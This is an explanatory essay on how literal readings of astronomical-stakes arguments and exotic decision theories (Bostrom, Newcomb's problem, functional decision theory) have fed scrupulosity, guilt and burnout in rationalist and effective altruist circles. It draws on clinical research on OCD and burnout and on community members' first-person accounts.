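# Psychological harms from taking existential stakes and exotic decision theory literally

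## The beliefs, the communities and the kinds of evidence

Since about 2010, members of a few overlapping intellectual communities, along with journalists and critics, have described people who seemed to become ill because of ideas about the far future. Some believed that humanity's survival depended on what they personally did, and others believed that they had to reason about agents they could never meet. They went on to suffer obsessive guilt, exhaustion, terror or, in a few cases, psychosis. A few small groups that held such beliefs became abusive, and prosecutors accuse members and associates of one of them, the Zizians, of killings.

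The ideas are mostly respectable. They come from moral philosophy and the theory of rational choice, and each makes more sense in its original setting than in a summary of the harms.

### Astronomical stakes

The claim of astronomical stakes is that present choices affect whether an enormous number of future lives will exist or go well. Its best-known source is *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom imagined a civilization advanced enough to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and asked what humanity loses by getting there late.

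Bostrom put the number of stars in the supercluster at about ten trillion (10¹³). A civilization that used each star to power computers might get 10⁴² operations per second from each one, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. On these figures, the supercluster could host about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, so each second of delay would lose roughly 10²⁹ potential lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, Bostrom also gave a smaller estimate based on ten billion biological humans living around each star. That makes 10²³ people, and a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

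Bostrom argued that delay hardly matters, though the per-second figure is easy to mistake for the paper's conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so waiting a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total value, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* therefore suggests reserving "waste" for the value lost through delay and "stakes" for the value that would be lost if expansion failed.

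Getting from "the future is big" to "my choices matter enormously" also requires the concept of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Suppose that something a person does raises the chance of settling the supercluster by one in a trillion. Using Bostrom's lower population of 10²³, that action has an expected value of a hundred billion lives, more than ten times the number of people now alive. The multiplication is correct, but the one-in-a-trillion figure is a guess at something nobody can measure, and with stakes this large almost any guess above zero gives a huge answer.

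None of this obliges anyone to act without a moral view, usually consequentialism, which holds that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Bostrom addressed his argument mainly to utilitarians, consequentialists who add up everyone's well-being, and he stated its assumptions openly. The future lives must be worth living, and a person's welfare must not count for less because many others are already happy or (within limits) because that person lives later. He thought people who care chiefly about those who exist now, or will exist anyway, should weigh speed as well as safety, and that mixed moral views might or might not lead to his conclusion. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of academic philosophers, 31% of 1,741 respondents accepted or leaned toward consequentialism. Its two main rivals, deontology (an ethics of duties) and virtue ethics, drew 32% and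 37%, and respondents could pick more than one.

### Acausal reasoning

Acausal reasoning means choosing as if one's decision determines what other agents do, when those agents are similar to oneself or predict one's choices, even though the decision has no causal effect on them. The subject grew out of small puzzles with dollar payoffs.

The most famous is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives it in its usual form. A person must decide whether to take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B only if she expected the person to leave A behind. She has already made her prediction and left.

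People who take only B can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. People who take both will usually find B empty, so they can expect 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. These figures favor taking only B. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in B or it isn't, and the choice can't change that. In either case, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than B alone. Among the 1,071 philosophers who answered this question for PhilPapers, 39% favored both boxes, 31% favored one, and the rest gave some other answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same poll, reports a much wider gap among 48 decision theorists, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one.

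The second puzzle replaces the predictor with a copy. Two prisoners who are exact psychological twins sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each prisoner cares only about her own payoff and knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what an act brings about, defects because defecting pays an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. The agent Yudkowsky and Soares prefer reasons that she and her twin are following the same argument, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. She cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

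Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are attempts to turn that line of thought into a general rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory, which LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory* summarizes as deciding as though one determines the output of the abstract computation one implements. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes its ideal agent as acting as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make in advance. Functional decision theory dates from 2017 and replaced timeless decision theory. In all three, one chooses a procedure or policy, rather than the single act chosen in standard theories, and counts the results wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it, including in a predictor's head.

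These decision theories' treatment of threats matters most for what went wrong later. A blackmailer who can foresee a refusal has no reason to make the threat, so it is better to be the kind of person who refuses, and under these theories one should keep refusing even after a threat has arrived. In a parallel case on LessWrong, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Carrying out the warning would harm her more than the theft did, but it can still be rational for her to be someone who would do it, provided that people like Bob seldom steal from such people and she rarely has to follow through. The whole argument depends on that condition, which is the part most likely to fail when someone (the Zizians are the notorious case) applies the reasoning to landlords and police.

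These theories of rational choice concern how an agent should pursue whatever goals it has, even entirely selfish ones like those of the twin in the example. They are not moral codes, and nobody can derive a duty from them without first assuming one.

These ideas are also contested, by sympathizers as well as critics. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) explained why he had not recommended the 2017 paper for publication when he refereed it for a philosophy journal. Suppose that a single payment of $1 will stop a blackmailer from ruining you, and that you will never face such a choice again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Refusers attract less blackmail, but that does not help someone who is already being blackmailed. He conceded that neither he nor the other side could prove their view from neutral premises. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares,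 2020) has since defended the theory in a leading journal.

Dai's doubts carry more weight because he devised the updateless theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that he was no longer sure the approach was "on the right track" and listed seven problems, most of them unsolved. One is that the theory assumes an agent that can inspect its own source code and work out how its choices correlate with those of others, which humans can't do. In a remark collected in *Application of functional updateless timeless decision theory to everyday life*, he guessed that the correlations between ordinary people's decisions are "probably pretty low" and that his theory probably recommends nothing unusual for most human choices, including voting and giving to charity. He added that this was only an intuition, since he did not know how to do the calculation.

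### The communities

The rationalist community is the network that grew around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think, known as the Sequences, and the online forum LessWrong. Its center is the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses, workplaces and friends. Many members expect people to soon build an artificial intelligence more capable than humans, and think it may kill everyone.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, but its members also put a great deal of money and work into causes, such as global health, that involve no speculation about the far future.

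Two organizations come up repeatedly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, studies the danger that advanced AI could escape human control. It funded the functional decision theory paper and employed both people who wrote it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches workshops on reasoning. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan (2025) reports that CFAR tried new techniques on outside volunteers, mostly for about an hour each, and kept the ones that seemed to leave people better off. Brennan also reports that CFAR at times failed to keep teaching, managing staff and therapy separate.

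### Taking ideas seriously

Rationalists prize a habit they call "taking ideas seriously", which Will Newsome's *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010) described as changing a belief and then updating every other belief it affects. One example was losing one's religion, which leaves a person with much else to rethink. The opposite is compartmentalization, as when a scientist weighs evidence at work but not in matters of religion. Brennan's definition of the habit includes acting on the implications. Rationalists also prize "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even by unusual or rule-breaking means. Brennan credits the two traits with some successes, such as early and correct alarm about Covid-19, but considers the combination dangerous. Unlike normal behavior, which countless people have already tried, a new theory of how to live is untested.

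Community members discussed the danger openly. Newsome warned in his post that "taking certain ideas seriously is not always best for your mental health", and he later disowned the post. One commenter replied that minds have compartments for the same reason warships do, to stop damage from spreading, and that almost every intelligent person holds at least one bad idea that would do harm if it escaped its compartment. Another countered that bulkheads are a poor arrangement if they let the crew ignore the holes. *Taking Ideas Seriously*, LessWrong's short definition of the habit, concedes that it can leave people open to "convincing-but-wrong arguments".

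Taking a model literally means going further and treating its output as an instruction, with no allowance for error in the model or in oneself. Someone who takes Bostrom's argument seriously might change careers or give money to pandemic research, while someone who takes it literally might believe that 10²⁹ people fail to exist for every second they spend idle. That belief misuses the number, which estimates the loss from delaying a whole civilization's expansion. Its inputs could also be wrong by many powers of ten, and Bostrom introduced it only to argue that something else matters more.

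Decision theory lends itself to the same mistake, because its puzzles stipulate that the agent's beliefs are correct. In a puzzle by the philosopher William MacAskill, an agent sees a live bomb in the left-hand box and can avoid it, at a small cost, by taking the right-hand box. A nearly infallible predictor placed the bomb only because it expected the agent to go right. Functional decision theory still favors the left-hand box, because agents who reliably go left almost never find a bomb there. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a sympathetic attempt to make that verdict palatable, sensibly adds in a footnote that anyone who seemed to be in this position in real life should rethink their assumptions and seriously wonder whether they had gone mad. The puzzle rules out such doubts, but real people can have them, and many of the worst cases involve someone who stopped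 questioning their own beliefs.

### What the evidence can show

Much of the evidence about these harms comes from first-person accounts, usually blog posts. These are often the only record of how someone got from an argument to a breakdown, and they are good evidence of what the person felt and believed. They are weaker evidence of causes, because the writer is recalling a confused period from a calmer one. Someone who became psychotic while thinking about decision theory may not know whether the theory caused the psychosis or only supplied its subject matter.

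Interviews let a second person compare several such stories. Brennan spoke to ten people associated with various troubled groups and is unusually frank about the limits of the interviews. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included exes and former clients. These ties encourage candor but make Brennan less detached. The Zizians have no former members to talk to, so anything about their inner life is "inherently speculative".

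Surveys can show how common an experience is, which individual stories cannot, but only among the people who reply. A person who has burned out and left a movement is unlikely to fill in its annual questionnaire.

Court filings are the best source for dates, places and physical acts. A complaint or indictment sets out what prosecutors allege, and a defense motion gives the accused's response, but only a plea or a verdict settles guilt. Filings often include little about motive, since prosecutors can usually prove a crime without explaining the beliefs behind it.

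Some evidence comes from clinical studies of other populations, such as patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, overworked doctors and former members of religious sects. These studies have the proper samples and comparison groups that the other kinds of evidence lack. They can show that a mechanism is real, for instance that seeking reassurance feeds anxiety, but they don't show how often it operates among people who worry about AI or the far future.

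Apart from the surveys, the evidence from inside these communities mostly starts with someone who was harmed and works backward. Without base rates, it is hard to say how far the beliefs are to blame. Most people who hold these beliefs come to no visible harm. Consequentialism and one-boxing are ordinary positions in philosophy departments, and Brennan, who catalogued the disasters, still calls the rationalist community as a whole "remarkably functional". One of Brennan's interviewees, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the observable universe depended on his learning to program. He suspects that nobody can keep that up forever, but he learned to program and his mood lifted. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health.

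## How enormous stakes become guilt without limit

### The price of an evening off

A woman might guess that her career will lower the risk of human extinction by one in a billion, which sounds modest. She assumes that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a figure from a passage by Bostrom that David Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom called the figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. It assumes only that a billion people at a time, each living a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. A billionth of 10¹⁶ is 10⁷, so she values her career at ten million lives.

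Forty years of full-time work is about 80,000 hours, so saving ten million lives over a career works out to 125 lives an hour. If she takes four hours off for dinner with a friend, she saves 500 fewer lives by this calculation. These are lives in expectation, most of them people who would never have been born, but that is hard to keep in mind late at night.

Most decisions about rest weigh things of roughly the same size. Another hour at the desk gets a bit more done and leaves you a bit more tired. Here an hour of work is worth 125 lives, and no tiredness or loneliness that one person can feel comes close. The comparison favors work at six o'clock and still does at midnight. Working late doesn't make tomorrow's work less valuable either, so each of those hours is also worth 125 lives. Even if she is a thousand times less useful than she guessed, stopping for dinner still means losing half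 a life. If she uses the 10²³ people from Bostrom's older paper, it means losing five billion.

The calculation has mistakes. The figure of 125 is an average over a whole career, and the fourth hour of work on a tired evening is worth much less than that. Thorstad also argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, partly because surviving this century only gets humanity to the next one, which has dangers of its own. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to last about a hundred more centuries, rather than the ten million in Bostrom's figure. That reduces the number of future lives to 10¹¹, and the expected loss from going to dinner to one two-hundredth of a life.

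This is a good reason to distrust the 500. It is less useful against guilt, because anyone can dispute the 1%, and because people have made themselves ill with much smaller numbers. Tyler Alterman, who helped build several effective altruist organizations, describes his own case in *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022). He had read an article that put the cost of saving a child's life at about $800. He reckoned that he could raise that much in a couple of hours, roughly the length of a film. He concluded that if he watched a film instead, a child would die and he would be a murderer. His reasoning needed only an estimate of the lives he could save per hour and the belief that failing to save someone is the same as killing them. Astronomical stakes make that estimate larger and harder to dispute.

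### Rest as a tool

Effective altruists usually reply by accepting the arithmetic and arguing that overworked people have done it badly. Someone who works 70 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, and collapses after two years has worked 7,000 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week for twenty years has worked 40,000. If each hour of work saves 125 lives, the person who collapsed has saved over four million fewer lives.

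This is right as far as it goes, and plenty of people have needed to hear it. But the example assumes that the faster worker collapses. Anyone who could keep up 70 hours a week for twelve years would work more hours than the slower worker does in twenty, and few ambitious people in their twenties expect to be the one who breaks. The example also assumes that there will be twenty years. If advanced AI is going to settle humanity's fate in two years, the faster worker can put in 7,000 hours before then and the slower one only 4,000. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, a LessWrong essay on AI risk, reports that various people had put parts of their normal lives on hold for that reason.

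A deeper objection is that the reply permits rest only as a tool. Dinner is acceptable because it improves tomorrow's work, so an evening that doesn't restore you is still a waste, and you have to keep checking whether it is working. Alterman tried living this way. He had spent a couple of years working 12 to 14 hours a day, weekends included, and had given up art, old friends and phoning his mother. When he began to flag, he let himself have films and poems again so that he could keep working. While he watched the films, he was thinking in the back of his head, "Refresh me faster!" He went dancing by a lake in Oakland and wondered how to dance in a way that was useful.

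His old pleasures stopped reviving him. He lost the will to live and spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying on mattresses. He saw the same drawback in therapy, medication, exercise and the other standard treatments: if they worked, he would have to go back to being an instrument. According to the productivity argument, his recovery was worth having because it would restore his output, which he had come to dread.

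Other things may have contributed. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Alterman had also had a mysterious gut condition. Alterman replied that his burnout and depression preceded it by about nine months, and that the condition then made everything much worse.

### Whether morality can ask for everything

Philosophers had argued about limitless obligation for decades before anyone applied it to the far future. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", written in 1971, Peter Singer imagines passing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that you should wade in, even though it would ruin your clothes. Singer argues that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He thinks distance makes no difference, so a child dying abroad has the same claim to our help as the child in the pond.

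The demand to give repeats after each donation, because there is another child to save and the next donation is also small compared with a life. Singer recognized this, and on the strong version of his principle, a person should keep giving until giving more would hurt her as much as it helped anyone else. That would leave her very badly off, but it is still a limit. If 125 lives depend on each hour, even that limit disappears, because nothing that could happen to one person is of comparable importance.

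The demandingness objection is that a moral theory that requires this much of people must be mistaken. Singer's defenders answer that the objection counts only the donor's losses, and that a morality that lets people keep their money is also demanding for those who die of malaria. Neither side has a conclusive argument, and in practice most people settle on a number. Amy Berg (2024) observes that effective altruists more or less treat giving 10% of one's earnings as the benchmark for belonging, a figure familiar from Jewish, Christian and Latter-day Saint tithes. Singer's argument gives no reason to choose 10% in particular, but the figure helps an anxious person because somebody else chose it, so she can give that much and be finished. Effective altruists have no equally settled figure for how much time to give.

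In *Moral Saints* (1982), Susan Wolf defined a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and said she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were saints. She objected that the moral virtues, in such an extreme form, leave no room for non-moral ones, a problem that Ted Sider's teaching handout *Wolf on Moral Saints* labels "crowding out". A person who spends every spare hour feeding the hungry has no time to read novels or learn the oboe. Wolf thought that moral perfection is a poor model for a human life, even if the saint is not mistaken about morality, and that people can have good non-moral reasons for not aiming at it.

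Robert Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that real saints don't fit Wolf's portrait. He found Saint Francis more eccentric than bland, and thought that saints typically have an exceptional capacity for joy. The criticism is fair, but it makes Alterman's way of life look worse, because if Adams is right, someone who has turned himself into a joyless instrument hasn't even become a saint.

On Wolf's view, unlike in the productivity argument, dinner can be worth having because dinner is good. A strict consequentialist will say that she has simply declined to count the 500 lives, and she has in the sense that she denies that counting them settles how a person should live.

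### Small chances of enormous payoffs

Another way out is to refuse to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. The best-known reason to do so is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger says that unless you give him five dollars, he will use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people. You don't believe him, but suppose you give his story one chance in 10²⁴. If he says 10³⁰ people, the expected loss is a million lives, and if that doesn't persuade you, he can name a bigger number. Someone who maximizes expected value without limit seems bound to hand over the money.

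Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism, which is a technical term here, not an insult. It holds that any guaranteed outcome, however good, is worse than a gamble with a tiny chance of success, provided the prize is big enough. Hayden Wilkinson, who has defended fanaticism at length, asks whether to give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly use it to prevent one death from malaria, or to speculative physics research that will almost certainly fail but might lead to a vast number of blissful lives in the distant future. Most people want to choose the malaria charity, but Wilkinson thinks this answer has worse implications than they realize.

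The problem is easiest to see in a chain of trades. Someone who is certain to save a thousand people could trade that for a 99.9% chance of saving ten thousand, which looks like a good trade. They could then keep trading, each time cutting the chance by a thousandth of its current value and multiplying the number saved by ten. No single trade looks worse than the one before it. After about 20,700 trades, the chance is one in a billion and the number of people has more than 20,000 digits. If every trade was an improvement, and improvements add up, the final gamble is better than saving a thousand people for certain.

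Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory must accept one of three unpleasant options. A reckless theory accepts the final gamble. A timid theory rejects some swap along the way, and so will pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Tomi Francis, in a summary of the paper, illustrates the first two with everyday examples: recklessness is like borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow, and timidity is like running out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops.

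Being timid wouldn't necessarily defeat the case for caring about distant generations, either. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues that one can discount very small probabilities, and so escape the mugger, while keeping that case. One difficulty with discounting is that small chances add up across people. If a million researchers each have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, and each rounds it down to zero, together they have ignored a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it.

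So the woman at dinner can't cite a settled result in decision theory that excuses her. But the dispute is about which gambles are better, not about whether anyone who takes the worse option deserves to feel like a murderer. Beckstead and Thomas could prove their theorem and still rest with the paradox unresolved. Someone who feels that she must resolve it before she may rest has a different kind of problem from the theoretical one.

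### How scrupulosity works

Clinicians see that problem in patients who have never heard of expected value. Scrupulosity is an obsessive fear of having done wrong, and is often a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have unwanted thoughts that cause distress, which they relieve with acts or mental routines called compulsions.

The guilt starts with an intrusive doubt, such as "Did I lie to her?" or "Should I be working?" Most people have thoughts like these and forget them. The psychologist Paul Salkovskis argued in 1985 that they become obsessions through an inflated sense of responsibility, which leads people to take the thought to mean that harm is coming and that they must stop it. He listed some assumptions that such patients tend to make, including that failing to prevent harm is as bad as causing it and that a low probability of harm doesn't reduce one's responsibility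 for it.

A simple consequentialism treats letting people die like killing them. Expected value shrinks with the probability, but a stake of 10¹⁶ lives can keep it large even when the probability is very small. An altruist who feels guilty about her career for these reasons may have made no error that a therapist could point to, whereas a man who washes his hands for hours in case he infects a stranger has usually got the odds badly wrong.

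The next step is thought-action fusion, which Roz Shafran, Dana Thordarson and Stanley Rachman described in 1996. In its moral form, having a bad thought feels as wrong as doing the bad thing. In its likelihood form, thinking of a disaster seems to make it more likely, which matters much more for people who fear punishment by a future AI. The arithmetic contributes least to this step, because a consequentialist gives thoughts no moral weight of their own and has no reason to mind a stray wish to watch television. But someone who weighs the value of every hour can end up weighing the value of every thought. Alterman came to believe the stakes were too high for mind-wandering.

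The person then tries to relieve the feeling by checking, confessing, or repeatedly seeking reassurance that the fear is unfounded. Holly Elmore, an effective altruist who has scrupulosity, explained in her 2019 conference talk *Scrupulosity* that people often miss their own compulsions because they expect tapping and counting. Her examples include someone who feels wretched about factory farms and keeps looking for ways to make a vegan diet completely free of cruelty. One of her own compulsions is doubting herself, a habit she partly learned from scientists and rationalists, who admire it. In a community that values careful prioritization, compulsive checking can look just like diligence, because conscientious people also re-run estimates, reconsider their careers, and ask senior colleagues whether they are doing enough.

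The compulsion brings relief, but only briefly. As a small child, Elmore felt tormented about eating meat. When she stopped, the guilt vanished, and she learned to expect that the right rule would cure any distress. But relief teaches a person to repeat whatever brought it. The person never finds out that the doubt would have faded by itself, so it comes back. The International OCD Foundation's *Moral Scrupulosity* warns that there is always a reason to feel guilty about something, and describes a person who throws one plastic bottle in the wrong bin and feels responsible for the death of the planet. The far future provides endless reasons for guilt, because nobody can check the one-in-a-billion probability and there is always some further consideration that might reverse the answer.

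### Measuring it and treating it

The standard measure is the Penn Inventory of Scrupulosity, a questionnaire that originally had 19 statements, each rated from 0 to 4. Some concern fear of sin, such as guilt about immoral thoughts, and the rest concern fear of God, such as worry that God is upset with you. In *The Effect of Trait and State Disgust on Fear of God and Sin*, an experiment with 165 people, those who had just looked at disgusting pictures averaged 13.8, compared with 10.8 for a control group. The effect was small, but it shows that scores vary with circumstances, which is a reason not to read much into a single one. The religious wording is a bigger problem here, because an atheist could be tormented by the thought of trillions of unborn people and still score zero on every statement about God.

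The main treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which the patient deliberately and repeatedly faces whatever sets off the guilt, without performing the compulsion, until the distress weakens. Edna Foa and colleagues tested it in a 2005 trial with 122 adults who had OCD. Of those who began the therapy, 62% were much or very much improved after twelve weeks, compared with 42% on the drug clomipramine and 8% on a placebo. The trial included patients with all kinds of OCD, so the results don't show how well the treatment works for scrupulosity in particular, let alone for scrupulosity about human extinction.

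*From Doubt to Direction* (2025), a paper on scrupulous children, calls the method the gold standard but reports that therapists struggle to tell a religious practice from a compulsion, and that some hold back for fear of offending the family. It recommends working with the family's religious leaders. A secular altruist's therapist has a similar difficulty but no religious leader to consult. Alterman gave up on therapists because they treated his altruism itself as the illness. Someone respected within the movement, who can say with authority that its ethics does not require this, might partly fill that role.

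For the woman in the example, an exposure might be to take Saturday off without calculating what she lost by not working, confessing it to anyone, or telling herself that it will make Monday more productive. The last part is the hardest. The argument about 7,000 and 40,000 hours is sound advice for planning a year, but if she recites it at dinner to quiet a pang of guilt, it becomes another piece of reassurance that she will need again at the next dinner.

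### The community's own remedies

Effective altruists noticed the problem early and have written a great deal about it. The most substantial attempt to address it is *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays by Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory. Soares considers guilt an unhealthy and inefficient source of motivation, and finds it especially common among effective altruists. He tells readers to find something they want to change in the world, and to refuse to do anything merely because they "should". If they fear that something important won't get done without that word, he tells them to do it because they want it done. He compares people who feel guilty whenever they stop before exhaustion to runners who sprint at the start of a marathon.

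Soares wants readers to feel like "worthwhile human beings" even when they stop before they are exhausted, which directly addresses the guilt. Yet according to the series' introduction, we will also be measured "only by what actually happens". He changes the motive but keeps the standard of judgment. That is probably fine for a reader who is merely tired and discouraged, but a scrupulous reader may go back to judging themselves by that standard.

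Julia Wise's remedy is cruder and, for that reader, perhaps safer. In *Cheerfully*, Wise (2013) recalls telling her father that it would be immoral for her to have children, because they would take time and money from better causes. When he said that this didn't sound likely to make her happy, she replied, "My happiness is not the point." A few years later she was bitter and miserable, and she and her husband set aside enough money to raise a child. Just having permission made her excited about the future again. Her rule, which requires no estimates, is to test what you can give up without great pain and to stop when something is making you bitter. Even she adds, though, that being satisfied with her life probably makes her more useful than "a broken-down altruist" would be.

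In *Burnout and self-care* (2015), Wise draws on her training as a social worker. Nurses, therapists and clergy learn to expect exhaustion and to keep boundaries, and her workplace asked every prospective employee how they looked after themselves. She also suggests keeping separate budgets for different goals, so that nobody judges money for a friend's fundraiser, or a morning making pancakes with the children, by how many lives it saves. This limits where people apply the arithmetic, as Wolf would have wanted, without requiring them to refute it.

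It is hard to say how well any of this works. *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good*, from the career charity 80,000 Hours, collects the stories of sixteen of its podcast guests. One of them, William MacAskill, says he is five to ten times happier since he learned to work sustainably. That is encouraging, but podcasts and surveys tend to miss the people who broke down and left.

Advice and success don't reliably relieve the guilt. *I'm never satisfied* describes a writer's departure from a large funder's AI team. The writer had become well established there and had helped shape how a team of about 45 people thought. Even so, the first goodbye message that came to mind said that the writer was leaving after years of failing to add any value. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, describes recurring patterns that go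 well beyond gloom about the future. The therapist altered the cases to protect clients, and sees only people who seek help.

### Conscience or disorder

Having demanding ethics doesn't make someone ill. Elmore uses the ordinary clinical test, under which scrupulosity counts as a disorder only if it causes distress and interferes with a person's functioning. Someone who gives away half her income and works long hours without distress doesn't meet it.

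The test leaves some hard cases, because a sincere altruist may feel distress about real suffering, and sacrifice always interferes with something. In these cases it helps to ask what the behavior achieves. An interview on scrupulosity from the Prindle Institute, an ethics center, describes a man who would not leave his house in case he said something racist and corrupted the people around him. His concern for others was real, but staying indoors did nothing for them. Similarly, an altruist who spends her nights recalculating her impact saves nobody by doing so. A good argument would relieve her only until the next doubt.

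*The philosophy paper that haunted me*, an essay by an animal activist, shows how easily a moral argument gets mixed up with personal guilt. The writer had co-founded a legal nonprofit, had faced arrest several times at demonstrations, and had come to believe that anyone who didn't work as hard as possible for animals was a moral failure. After burning out in 2023, the writer went traveling and tried Peter Singer's argument about a child drowning in a pond on strangers in hostels. Nobody could refute it, which the writer took as proof of being one of the few who could face what morality demands. A Dutch climate activist said that no one can carry the weight of the whole world. The writer noticed that this didn't refute Singer either, but also that weeks of scribbling in a notebook hadn't helped a single animal. Through therapy and meditation, the writer traced the guilt back to a childhood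 with a severely autistic brother, in which being good had meant needing nothing.

Elmore suspects that effective altruism attracts scrupulous people and then surrounds them with one another. This fits the account of the activist, who wanted to be good through self-denial long before encountering the philosophy. But therapy encourages people to look for causes in childhood, which may have shaped that account.

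Alterman got better by changing his ethics. He asked where his obligation came from, found no source outside himself, and decided that he had been forcing himself to do something he already wanted to do. Helping people then became one of several things he cared about for their own sake. The activist still thinks Singer is right, and has gone back to organizing campaigns for animals.

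## Burnout, despair and abandoned life plans

People use "burnout" for anything from a bad month to a collapse like Alterman's. The psychologist Christina Maslach, who developed the standard questionnaire for it, uses the word more narrowly. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) describes a response to prolonged stress at work with three components: overwhelming exhaustion, cynicism and detachment from the job, and a sense of ineffectiveness. Early researchers thought that demands first wear a person out, then she protects herself by caring less, and finally she starts to feel that she is failing.

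Detachment, the middle step, is awkward for anyone trying to prevent human extinction. A tired accountant can stop caring about accounts for a while and may get some rest that way, but someone who believes that lives depend on each hour of her work may take her detachment as proof that she is a bad person and feel more guilt.

Maslach and Leiter list six areas where a person and a job can be mismatched: workload, control, reward, community, fairness and values. They say that too much work leaves no time to recover and too little recognition makes people feel useless, but concede that researchers have rarely tested such causal claims directly. Bianchi and Schonfeld (2024), in *Beliefs about burnout*, doubt that work is the main cause. They cite an analysis of 48 longitudinal studies with 26,319 participants, in which job stressors such as workload had only small effects on later burnout. The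 analysis found better evidence that burned-out people go on to report more stressors. Bianchi and Schonfeld also think that burnout overlaps heavily with depression, and they worry that people who are told they have burnout will miss treatment for depression, which can end in suicide.

### What the work is like

Work on extinction risk has several of the features on Maslach's list. The most obvious is that nobody can see whether the work is succeeding. A researcher who lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion will never find out, because if humanity survives, it might have survived anyway. In VICE's *When Dismantling Power Dismantles You Instead*, Paul Gorski, an activist who studies activist burnout, says that burnout can follow when people feel that change is urgent but it comes slowly. AI safety researchers have it worse in one respect, because the systems that worry them keep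 improving quickly.

Jobs are also insecure, and even people who do well in this field can spend much of the year applying for their next position. A commenter on Julian Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) collected some figures. By one estimate, organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, which is probably an undercount. People who run training programs expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. MATS, a program that pairs trainees with experienced researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4% to 7%. When MATS followed up with one group of 18 people five months after they finished an extension of the program, three were unemployed.

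Rejection probably hurts more when an applicant believes that the world's survival depends on putting the most capable people in these jobs, and a committee has just decided that she isn't one of them.

Work can also take over everything else. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a summer its writer spent mostly at Constellation, an AI safety workspace in Berkeley. Being there changed whom the writer talked to and which careers seemed reasonable. The writer was mostly glad of this, but saw a fair amount of burnout among others on the same residency, and some people who felt isolated. Leaving can be hard too. One effective altruist gave up working with children for a career chosen for its impact, and was unproductive and unhappy in it for years. When they tried to go back, they could no longer do the old job as well.

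Values don't fit the list as easily as the other items. Maslach and Leiter expect trouble when a job conflicts with a person's ideals, but for the people in the previous section, the trouble seems to come from too close a match between the two. Most people who work on extinction risk chose it because of their ideals, so by Maslach and Leiter's measure they should be unusually safe. However, a person whose job is only a job can stop working at the end of the day, and the people in the previous section had no such limit.

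### Activists and aid workers

Movements without astronomical stakes have much the same problems. Chen and Gorski (2015), in *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists*, interviewed 22 activists in the United States, one of whom described a "culture of martyrdom". In related research by the same pair, summarized by The Society Pages, activists in education felt guilty about looking after themselves, or even about mentioning burnout. Activists of color also faced racism inside the movement, which hastened their burnout. When Gorski and his colleagues interviewed 17 animal rights activists, the activists talked about infighting and marginalization, as well as their own psychology and the culture of their organizations. A researcher who blames her exhaustion on the size of the far future may in fact be exhausted by how her colleagues treat her.

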